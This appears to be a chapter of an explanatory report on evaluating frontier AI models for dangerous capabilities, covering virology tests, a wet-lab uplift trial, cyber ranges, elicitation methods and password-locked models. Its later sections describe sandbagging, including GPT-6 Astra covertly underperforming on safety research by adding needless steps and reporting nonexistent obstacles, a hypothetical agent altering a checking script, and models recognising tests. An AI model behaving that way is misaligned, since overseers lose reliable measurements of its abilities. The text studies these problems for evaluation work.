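Test writers also tried to make written questions closer to laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model can give practical help when an experiment goes wrong. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. To get a question right, the model must identify exactly which statements in a list are true. With five statements, random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time.

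On one virology test, virologists could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, and they answered about 22% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them on questions from their own specialities. METR explained that companies had been able to treat a model as unlikely to be dangerous if it did worse than experts on such tests. Once models beat the experts on most of these tests, companies could no longer use them to draw that conclusion.

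A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, though. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's score on VCT, describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Beam's developers also left out the 172 of the full version's 279 questions that need images, although a good deal of lab work depends on visual inspection. Two companies can therefore both report a VCT score without having run the same test.

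### A trial at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people do the physical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a real laboratory. Active Site led the work and ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The money came mainly from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and from two charitable funders. The Forum and one of the charities each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

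The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks with harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

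Four people in the model group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

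Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate handicap to a large advantage. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get started and make more progress, but did not clearly help them finish.

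### Why the results conflict

Models outscored virologists on written questions in the same year that novices gained no clear advantage from using models in laboratory work. This gap has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

The trial may have been too small. Its designers chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that increase.

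Another explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, the kind people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done such work, started from the same premise that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. But this explanation does not neatly fit the results of Hong and colleagues, who had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Novices managed it better than any other core task, and it was also where the models helped most.

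The novices may have been poor at using the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but the organisers did not assign how much each person used them, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The best evidence about weak prompting comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial with no bench work. It gave 57 novices written questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models could combine several of them, unlike participants in Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4. Access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models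 and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%.

Yet the models often did better alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, they scored 49.2% by themselves, while novices using them scored 25.3%. So novices miss much of what a model can offer, even when no physical skill is involved. They still gained far more in on-screen tasks than the bench trial detected, which suggests that weak prompting is only part of the explanation. The comparison is rough because the people and the tasks were different. A written question also defines the problem in advance, whereas a novice whose cells have died must first work out what to ask.

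The models' errors may also have contributed. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Hong and colleagues noted that specialised biology models had since reduced such errors, and warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

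A larger trial could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If novices given a correct written procedure still failed, the obstacle would be skill. If others, with an expert writing the prompts, succeeded where ordinary users had not, the obstacle would be prompting. Testing old and new models side by side would show how much the results depend on the model, and METR points out that adding a model is easy once the participants are there. Evaluators can also test a model without novices. With the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments, which tests the model's judgement about what to try next, though a model could do well at this and still be of little use to a beginner.

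### Practice networks in cybersecurity

Realistic tests are easier to build for hacking, because real attacks also happen on computers. Britain's AI Security Institute calls its test targets cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A complete takeover takes 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them. The agent has to sustain a long attack across many machines, whereas capture-the-flag exercises test single skills.

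In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

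The range is an easier target than most well-run companies. Nobody is defending it, it lacks common security software, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", is a proxy with an extra demand. It tests attacks on industrial equipment, but the agent first has to get through ordinary office systems. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems, so readers could not tell from its failure how it would handle the industrial part. The institute warned of this at the time. In May, the newer version completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

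### What makes a proxy acceptable

An evaluator should first explain in writing which step in a threat model her task stands for, what the task leaves out, and how a result should change estimates of the risk. The last part is the hardest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports an attempt to do this for the laboratory trial. Forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is only opinion, but it commits them to an interpretation before the result is known.

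A task designer also needs human baselines, which show how people do on the same task. For its 2024 task suite, METR used the times of real human attempts where it had them, and had people complete the best tasks to check that they could be done. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its narrower hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. In an uplift trial, the baseline is the group without a model. Before the Active Site trial, people disagreed widely about how much a novice could do with the internet alone, and the designers' guess was nearly three times too high.

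If the test is meant to rule out a danger, the evaluator has to check that it is easier than the real act in every respect that matters. The laboratory trial was easier in several ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they also worked alone for four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. A real attacker might face none of these limits, so the low success rates are less reassuring than they look.

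"The Last Ones" has no defenders, so it was a good test for ruling out danger while models still failed it. Now that models finish it, the institute is building ranges with active defences. These will help distinguish between the strongest models, but an agent that fails against a defended network may still be able to take over a company without defenders.

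## Drawing out a model's full capability

Even a well-chosen task gives a misleading score if the evaluator hasn't drawn out the model's full capability. In the server test, the evaluator gave the agent one prompt, a command line and forty commands. Someone with a stolen copy of the same model could train it on hundreds of repairs, connect it to the web and let it run for four thousand commands. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test draws out and the performance possible with further effort. A developer that ignores this gap will underestimate its model's capability and may leave out safeguards it promised.

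In March 2024, METR published guidelines for dealing with the gap between what a model shows in testing and what it can do. It gave three reasons for testing more than the model as it stands. First, someone who steals the weights, downloads them legally or works for the developer can train the model further. Second, even if the weights are secure, a popular model's users will try many prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. Third, a developer that has tuned its model to fail a particular test will find this harder to hide when the evaluator is working to raise the score.

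No evaluator can do all the work that other people might do over the following year to draw out a model's capabilities. METR proposed that evaluators do a moderate amount of this work, study the remaining failures, and judge which ones a little more work would fix.

### METR's guidelines

The first step is basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses its tools and keeps pursuing a goal. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and manage a task too long to fit in its context. The agent should be no worse at these basics than agents built on earlier models. METR supplied some agents but expected the companies to have significantly better ones. If there are several versions of the agent, the evaluator runs them all and uses the strongest, or explains why she expects the ones she picked to do best.

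The evaluator needs two sets of tasks. She uses the development set to improve the agent, and can change its prompt, tools or training whenever it fails. She saves the test set for the final score, because an agent tuned on the test tasks might do well on them but badly on other tasks.

METR sorted failures into three kinds, with a different rule for each. In the server test, they might look like this:

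| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would remove it on almost any task | The model refuses because it mistakes the repair for hacking | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, corrects that step and continues, or counts the run as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands how the server starts its programs | Lets the failure count, having tried to remove such failures on the development set |
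| Tradeoff: an easy fix for this task might do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of commands | Corrects it as if it were spurious, or tries to fix it on the development set and lets any remaining failures count |

The evaluator stops practicing on the development set once she has dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure in it. If new types keep appearing, she may stop after dealing with the five most important types.

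Failures caused by bugs are always spurious. METR suggested that a failure in the model's own behaviour is likely to be spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person without special knowledge of the task should be able to notice and correct it. For example, a model that always assumes a task is easier than it is may only need a reminder. If it sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, its judgement is poor, and METR would call that a real failure.

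The way an evaluator corrects for refusals can change whether the agent passes. Suppose the agent attempts the server repair ten times, succeeds twice, misdiagnoses the fault three times and refuses five times. The uncorrected score is 20%. If the evaluator removes the refusals and reruns those five attempts, she might expect a score of about 40%, the success rate when the agent did try. If she counts each refusal as a success, the score is 70%, which is above her pass mark of 60%. METR allowed both corrections. Counting refusals as successes is quicker and less likely to miss a danger, but it credits the agent with repairs it might not have managed.

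The evaluator also looks for signs that something else has gone wrong:

- The agent does much better on one task than on others of similar difficulty. The estimate of that task's difficulty may be wrong.
- Scores vary wildly between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, or the agent may sometimes crash.
- The agent often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation, or occasionally passes very hard ones, which suggests lucky guesses.
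- The agent does much better on the development set than on the test set. The evaluator may have fitted it too closely to the practice tasks.
- The total score falls significantly after the evaluator excludes or reruns some attempts. METR treated this as evidence of gaming.

METR made it harder to discard a model's successes than its failures. An evaluator who suspects that the model memorised a solution needs specific evidence beyond a high score, such as long verbatim passages from a published answer. Evaluators may change a task that seems too easy only if its code has a clear bug, or if people who attempt it again find it significantly easier than the original human testers did. These rules push scores upwards, which is sensible in a test meant to rule out danger.

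At the end, the evaluators write a report explaining every test run that fell short of the best score, and a third party can check it against the transcripts. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they added is large enough. They don't have to declare that no such improvement exists, since another team trying a hundred ideas might get lucky with one. METR suggested testing the declaration later by having another team try to beat the score, or by comparing the projected performance with how agents went on to perform.

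METR had not yet run a full evaluation in this way, nor confirmed by experiment that its three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Autonomy evals guide* adds that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour, and that evaluators may misclassify some of them. An easily fixed limitation may also never show up as a specific failure. An evaluator testing GPT-3 in 2020, before step-by-step prompting, would probably have recorded its wrong arithmetic answers as real failures.

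METR later followed the method in a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a simple scaffold and 77 tasks that take people from a few minutes to several hours. METR presented the report as illustrating part of what a proper evaluation would involve.

### What post-training added to GPT-4

The guidelines assume that basic fine-tuning matters a great deal and that further work has a limited effect. METR tested this assumption in a companion experiment with 195 tasks in 12 groups. Seventeen were server repairs. Others included writing a small web service, keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down, and estimating unfamiliar quantities. The researchers had not used any of these tasks to develop their agents.

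The study tested three versions of GPT-4 in the same scaffold, which could run commands and Python code. The first was the raw version, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the other two were later versions from March and June 2023. OpenAI's additional training, known as post-training, accounts for the difference between the versions.

Next, METR improved the scaffold around the June version. It switched to OpenAI's format for conversations and tool use, and then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight actions at each step and a second model chose the best. METR had trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

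| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, basic scaffold | 30% (± 6) |
| The same GPT-4 with all of METR's improvements | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's post-training raised performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added eight percentage points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Two published scaffolds, AutoGPT (a popular agent program) and a version of the ReAct design, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

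An evaluator who tests a raw model can miss most of what the model can do. If the raw model scores 5% and competent training alone would raise that to 30%, no sensible safety margin would cover the gap. But if a developer has already trained the model well for this kind of work, that is some evidence that a small team will struggle to improve it dramatically, so a moderate margin might be enough.

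This is weak evidence for any particular margin, though. The ranges for the last two agents overlap, so METR's work may have added nothing, or much more than eight points. The tasks were moderately easy and not especially related to dangerous capabilities. METR pointed out that OpenAI had probably done less to optimise GPT-4 for dangerous tasks, which may leave more room for easy improvements on them. METR could also fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's commercial service, whereas someone who stole the weights could train it in any way.

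Some design choices probably exaggerated the gains. METR picked some groups of tasks partly because a related agent could do a few of them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for raw GPT-4, and more work might have raised that baseline score.

### Gains measured as training compute

An improvement of a few percentage points on one set of tasks is hard to compare with a safety margin such as Anthropic's, which is a multiple of effective compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C*, then adds a technique that raises its score. If reaching the same score without the technique would have taken training compute *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

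In one example, a model answers a maths problem 100 times, and a copy trained to recognise correct solutions picks the best answer. With this technique, a model with 6 billion weights outscored one with 175 billion that didn't use it. The larger model had taken an estimated 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique helped the smaller model more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have.

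They calculated such gains from other people's published results. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step in writing | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
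| Picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 times |
| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who could never afford to train a leading model could still improve one. They suggested a safety buffer to allow for such improvements.

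A single technique could use up a margin of 6x, at least on the tasks it helps with. But these gains are usually narrower than those from a larger training run. For example, a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic but not at writing phishing emails. Some of the estimates also depend heavily on the method used. For a model trained on scientific papers, direct comparison showed a gain of at least 67x in mathematics. Davidson and colleagues got 1,700x when they fitted a curve to the same data, and 1.2 million x when the model also took a vote among its answers. They considered some of these figures implausible.

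They seem more pessimistic than METR, but they mostly measured a technique against a baseline with little or no help, while METR was trying to improve a model that OpenAI had already trained well. They estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, and METR found that OpenAI's post-training raised scores about as much as the step between those two generations. On their scale, then, the 26 points gained from post-training (METR's unrounded figure) were roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, METR's own eight-point gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(8/26), or about two, which a 6x margin would cover. If the true improvement was 20 points, about the most the error ranges could allow, it was equivalent to nearly 6x and would use up the whole margin.

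This calculation can't show what several techniques would achieve together, or how much they would help with a dangerous task. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the available data weren't enough to forecast such gains over time. They wanted experiments that directly use dangerous-capability benchmarks to test how well techniques combine.

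### Models with a known hidden ability

An elicitation method is easiest to judge on a model whose abilities the evaluator already knows. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because they knew how well the models did with it, they could measure how much of the hidden ability each method recovered.

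The tests covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code. In the programming test, the locked model had about seven billion weights and imitated the poor answers of a model with one billion.

Fine-tuning on good examples usually worked, and needed surprisingly few of them. On tasks with long written answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also improved the model in the others, even when each area had its own password. Examples from a subject where the model had not been locked were much less effective.

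Training on poor examples left some of the models' ability hidden. After Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. More examples of the same quality did not close the gap. This matters for real evaluations because Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 had hidden abilities beyond those of its predecessor, this method might not have brought them all out.

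An evaluator who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them. If so, she can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on feedback about its own attempts. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, repeating this process for 50 rounds in all. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and finding mistakes in code.

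It worked less well in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never solved a problem. If 20% of a model's first attempts are correct, 640 attempts produce about 128 right answers, more than enough for the 64 training examples. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, 640 attempts usually produce one right answer or none, and nearly all the training examples will be wrong. When the locked model imitated random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

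Fine-tuning is therefore least dependable when a model has an ability that no available person or model can demonstrate, and its ordinary attempts almost never succeed. The ability to design a new kind of weapon might be an example.

Real hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than these password-locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks well shortly before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to recover. In an experiment with very small models, recovering an ability took two to four times as many examples when it had been hidden from the start of training. They also did not simulate a developer that deliberately makes its model resist fine-tuning. A password hides only what the model can already do, so they did not test what new tools or long further training could add.

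METR suggested, but did not require, running a full evaluation on a password-locked model, in which an ability has been deliberately hidden, to see whether the locked and unlocked versions get the same score. This would catch an elicitation method too weak to find the hidden ability, much as a chemist can check a test on a sample known to contain the substance.

### Running out of time with o1-preview

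In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. METR ran both models on its tests of autonomy and AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

METR's reasons fit the problem the guidelines had described. The models were strong at reasoning and planning, and a little work on the scaffold had substantially improved their performance. A high share of the remaining failures looked fixable, but METR reportedly had about ten days, which was not enough time to fix them.

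The measured score was reassuring, but the agent was only half-finished. The evaluators might underestimate the model if they counted its fixable failures against it, or overestimate it if they disregarded them all. More time would have narrowed the range between these two scores.

Testers may also receive different versions of a model as they work. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that outside red teamers were given snapshots of the models from early August to mid-September, at different stages of training and with different safeguards. A scaffold that suits one snapshot may not suit the next. This problem is worse with new kinds of model, because evaluators have the least experience with them just when a developer wants a quick answer.

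### A protocol for elicitation experiments

Evaluators can save time by keeping records of what worked. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) standardised how its teams study elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the work as "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods are inconsistent and often don't transfer between models or tasks.

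Under the protocol, a researcher chooses a baseline and a type of analysis, runs a pilot, and makes sure test answers have not leaked into the material she uses to improve the agent. She fixes any obvious failures, checks that the agent is using its tools properly, and tries all the prompting techniques that might help. She reports her successes and her failures, so colleagues don't repeat the failures.

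AISI also uses elicitation to represent particular attackers. A lone criminal might know a few prompting tricks, while a well-funded group could build a system of several models that criticise one another. An evaluator who has a specific attacker in mind can match her effort to what that attacker could do. This gives her a better reason to stop than feeling that she has tried hard enough, but it won't help if the attacker finds a method she doesn't know about.

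### Larger budgets and commercial scaffolds

Evaluators can try to draw out more of a model's capability simply by letting it run for longer. METR gave its GPT-4 agents up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by that point. By early 2026, it was giving Claude Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens and GPT-5 up to 16 million.

METR was also checking whether its scaffolds were limiting models' performance. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whose scaffolds they have optimised for their own models. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold then carries out the best one. Some people doubted METR's measurements because they expected the commercial scaffolds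 to do much better.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds by estimating two models' time horizons, each with two different scaffolds. METR then recalculated the estimates from many random samples of the data to see how often one scaffold beat the other. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

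METR wondered whether Claude Code would do better with more tokens, because its results had not clearly levelled off. When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The commercial scaffolds also caused failures like those METR had described two years earlier. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a task by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the last step, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR also had to rescore some correct answers that its software had rejected over extra spaces or line breaks. It thought small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve the commercial scaffolds. A version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might also do better, though METR doubted it would more than double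 the time horizon.

The fourfold budget is also a limited test of how much extra computation can improve performance. Davidson and colleagues describe a much larger effect in AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. A version that generated a million solutions per problem outscored one trained with about 100 times as much computation that generated only a thousand. AlphaCode could filter its solutions by running them on sample tests supplied with the problem, and then submit ten. METR's agents usually had no such check on their final answer. An attacker often has one, because he can see whether a break-in has worked, so performance that levels off in METR's tests might keep improving for him.

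For software tasks, one part of the elicitation gap seems to have shrunk. In 2024, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold, but in 2026, METR's general scaffolds did about as well as products that two leading developers had built for their own models. Those developers have a commercial reason to train models to be good agents, so the models evaluators now receive perform much closer to their full programming ability than raw GPT-4 did.

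Developers have no such reason to make their models good at planning a biological attack, and they train them to refuse. The gap may be much wider for that kind of task, and METR's comparison of scaffolds doesn't show whether it is. METR also didn't fine-tune the models in that comparison, although fine-tuning was the most effective method in the password experiments. For dangerous tasks and for gains from fine-tuning, evaluators have better ways than before to measure how much a known method adds, but little evidence that they are missing less capability.

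Even progress in software is becoming harder to track. In early 2026, METR reported that models had nearly saturated its expanded set of tasks, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to improve scores.

By the time it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated its scores as rough upper bounds on what a model could do in the real world, because it had found that agents rarely do as well there as on benchmarks. This is a reasonable judgement about ordinary use, but it rests on experience with systems already in use, and a skilled attacker may get more out of a model than their ordinary users do. METR's assessment also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or trained the model in a way that would make the results misleading.

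## Detecting underperformance and cheating in tests

Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning show what a model can do only if the model attempts the task and follows the rules, which models do not always do. A model may deliberately score below its ability, or its developer may arrange for it to do so. Evaluators call both sandbagging. A model may also score above its ability by exploiting a flaw in the test.

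### Why more runs do not help

Suppose three agents take the server repair test. The first could repair the server 80% of the time, but it deliberately fails half its runs, so it scores about 40%. The second always tries and succeeds 40% of the time. The third can repair the server only 20% of the time, but in a quarter of the runs it would otherwise fail, it alters the checking script to record a success. It therefore also scores 40%, which is 20% + (80% × 1/4).

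A model with true success rate *p* that holds back in a share *h* of its runs will score about *p*(1 − *h*). One that cheats in a share *c* of the runs it would otherwise fail will score about *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With 10,000 runs, the evaluator could measure each agent's score to within about one percentage point. She still could not tell the three agents apart, because she cannot calculate *p* from a score without knowing *h* and *c*, and she has measured neither.

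A model that deliberately underperforms on dangerous tasks will fail them even if it can do them, so its failures are not evidence of inability. Success is normally good evidence of ability, but not if the agent tampered with the test script. Tampering takes some skill at intrusion, which may itself be worrying, but that is not the skill the evaluator set out to measure.

Sandbagging is a greater threat than cheating to a test meant to rule out danger, because it produces false negatives. Cheating raises the score, but an evaluator who corrects for it too harshly can also get a false negative.

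### Evidence of sandbagging

In the first experiments, researchers told models to underperform or gave them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes the 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues that introduced the term "sandbagging". They told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. It did so, although it readily answered correctly under other instructions. In another study, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

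These experiments show that models can sandbag when someone sets up the conditions for it, but they are weaker evidence about what a model does in an ordinary evaluation. The results also do not hold for every model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo Research gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a report on a less artificial case, involving its newer model GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed account on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's researchers noticed in August that Astra added needless preliminary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

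OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety versions and 16% for the capability versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both.

OpenAI then checked whether Astra's written reasoning could explain the 6-point gap. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded outright refusals, and 4.7 points after it also excluded runs in which Astra wrote that it would quietly withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a brief expression of ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release. OpenAI thought excessive caution was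 the most likely explanation but could not rule out motives that Astra had not written down.

People disagreed about how sinister this was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to jailbreak. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply say it did not want to help.

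The motive matters for predicting where else a model will underperform, but either motive would make a measurement inaccurate. An evaluator who gave Astra a task it disliked could record a low score and mistake reluctance for inability. OpenAI's experiment covered research tasks, so it does not show that Astra underperforms on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. But its paired design could be useful for such tests because it can reveal underperformance without relying on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's automatic monitors had not flagged the behaviour.

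### Models that recognise a test

A model that deliberately underperforms only in tests has to recognise them, an ability evaluators call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research looked for it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and published the results in *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025).

In one of Apollo's scenarios, Claude took a ten-question exam in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. While working, it found a document in which its developers said they hoped it would do badly and warned that they would remove some of its knowledge if it scored high. Another model then read Claude's reasoning and extracted any passage in which Claude suspected it was being tested. The second model had to distinguish the exam, which the prompt announced, from the hidden test of whether Claude would fail on purpose.

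In one version of this scenario, Claude mentioned the hidden test in up to 33% of runs. Apollo thought this awareness very likely affected Claude's behaviour. In Apollo's other scenarios, models that answered without reasoning beforehand mentioned a test in at most 1% of runs, but they may have recognised one without writing it down.

How often a model mentions being tested is a lower bound on how often it is aware of being tested, and mentions can fall while awareness rises. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did. But Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports other analysis suggesting that the model could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was less aware of being tested, or that it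 mentioned its awareness less often.

Anthropic has also looked for signs of test awareness in models' internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the findings. The judge linked awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had not estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

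Models can do worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what people fear. In November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of how well six models heed warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. The Argentine news site Infobae describes the results in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They often recognised a test but mistook its purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model always looks better under test.

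Most of this evidence comes from propensity tests. Capability tests are usually easy to recognise as tests, but awareness is less of a problem there because a model can know it is being tested and still do its best. Awareness makes strategic sandbagging possible, but it is not evidence that a model is sandbagging.

OpenAI also tries to make its propensity tests harder to recognise by replaying records of real use with a new model. For coding agents, another model imitates the responses of the original tools. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real record from a pair, it picked the imitation 42% of the time (random guessing would give 50%), so the imitations were fairly convincing. Mentions of grading or monitoring were very rare in these replays. But records of ordinary use contain few attempts to build a weapon, so this method does little to help measure dangerous capabilities.

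### Blind trials of the detection methods

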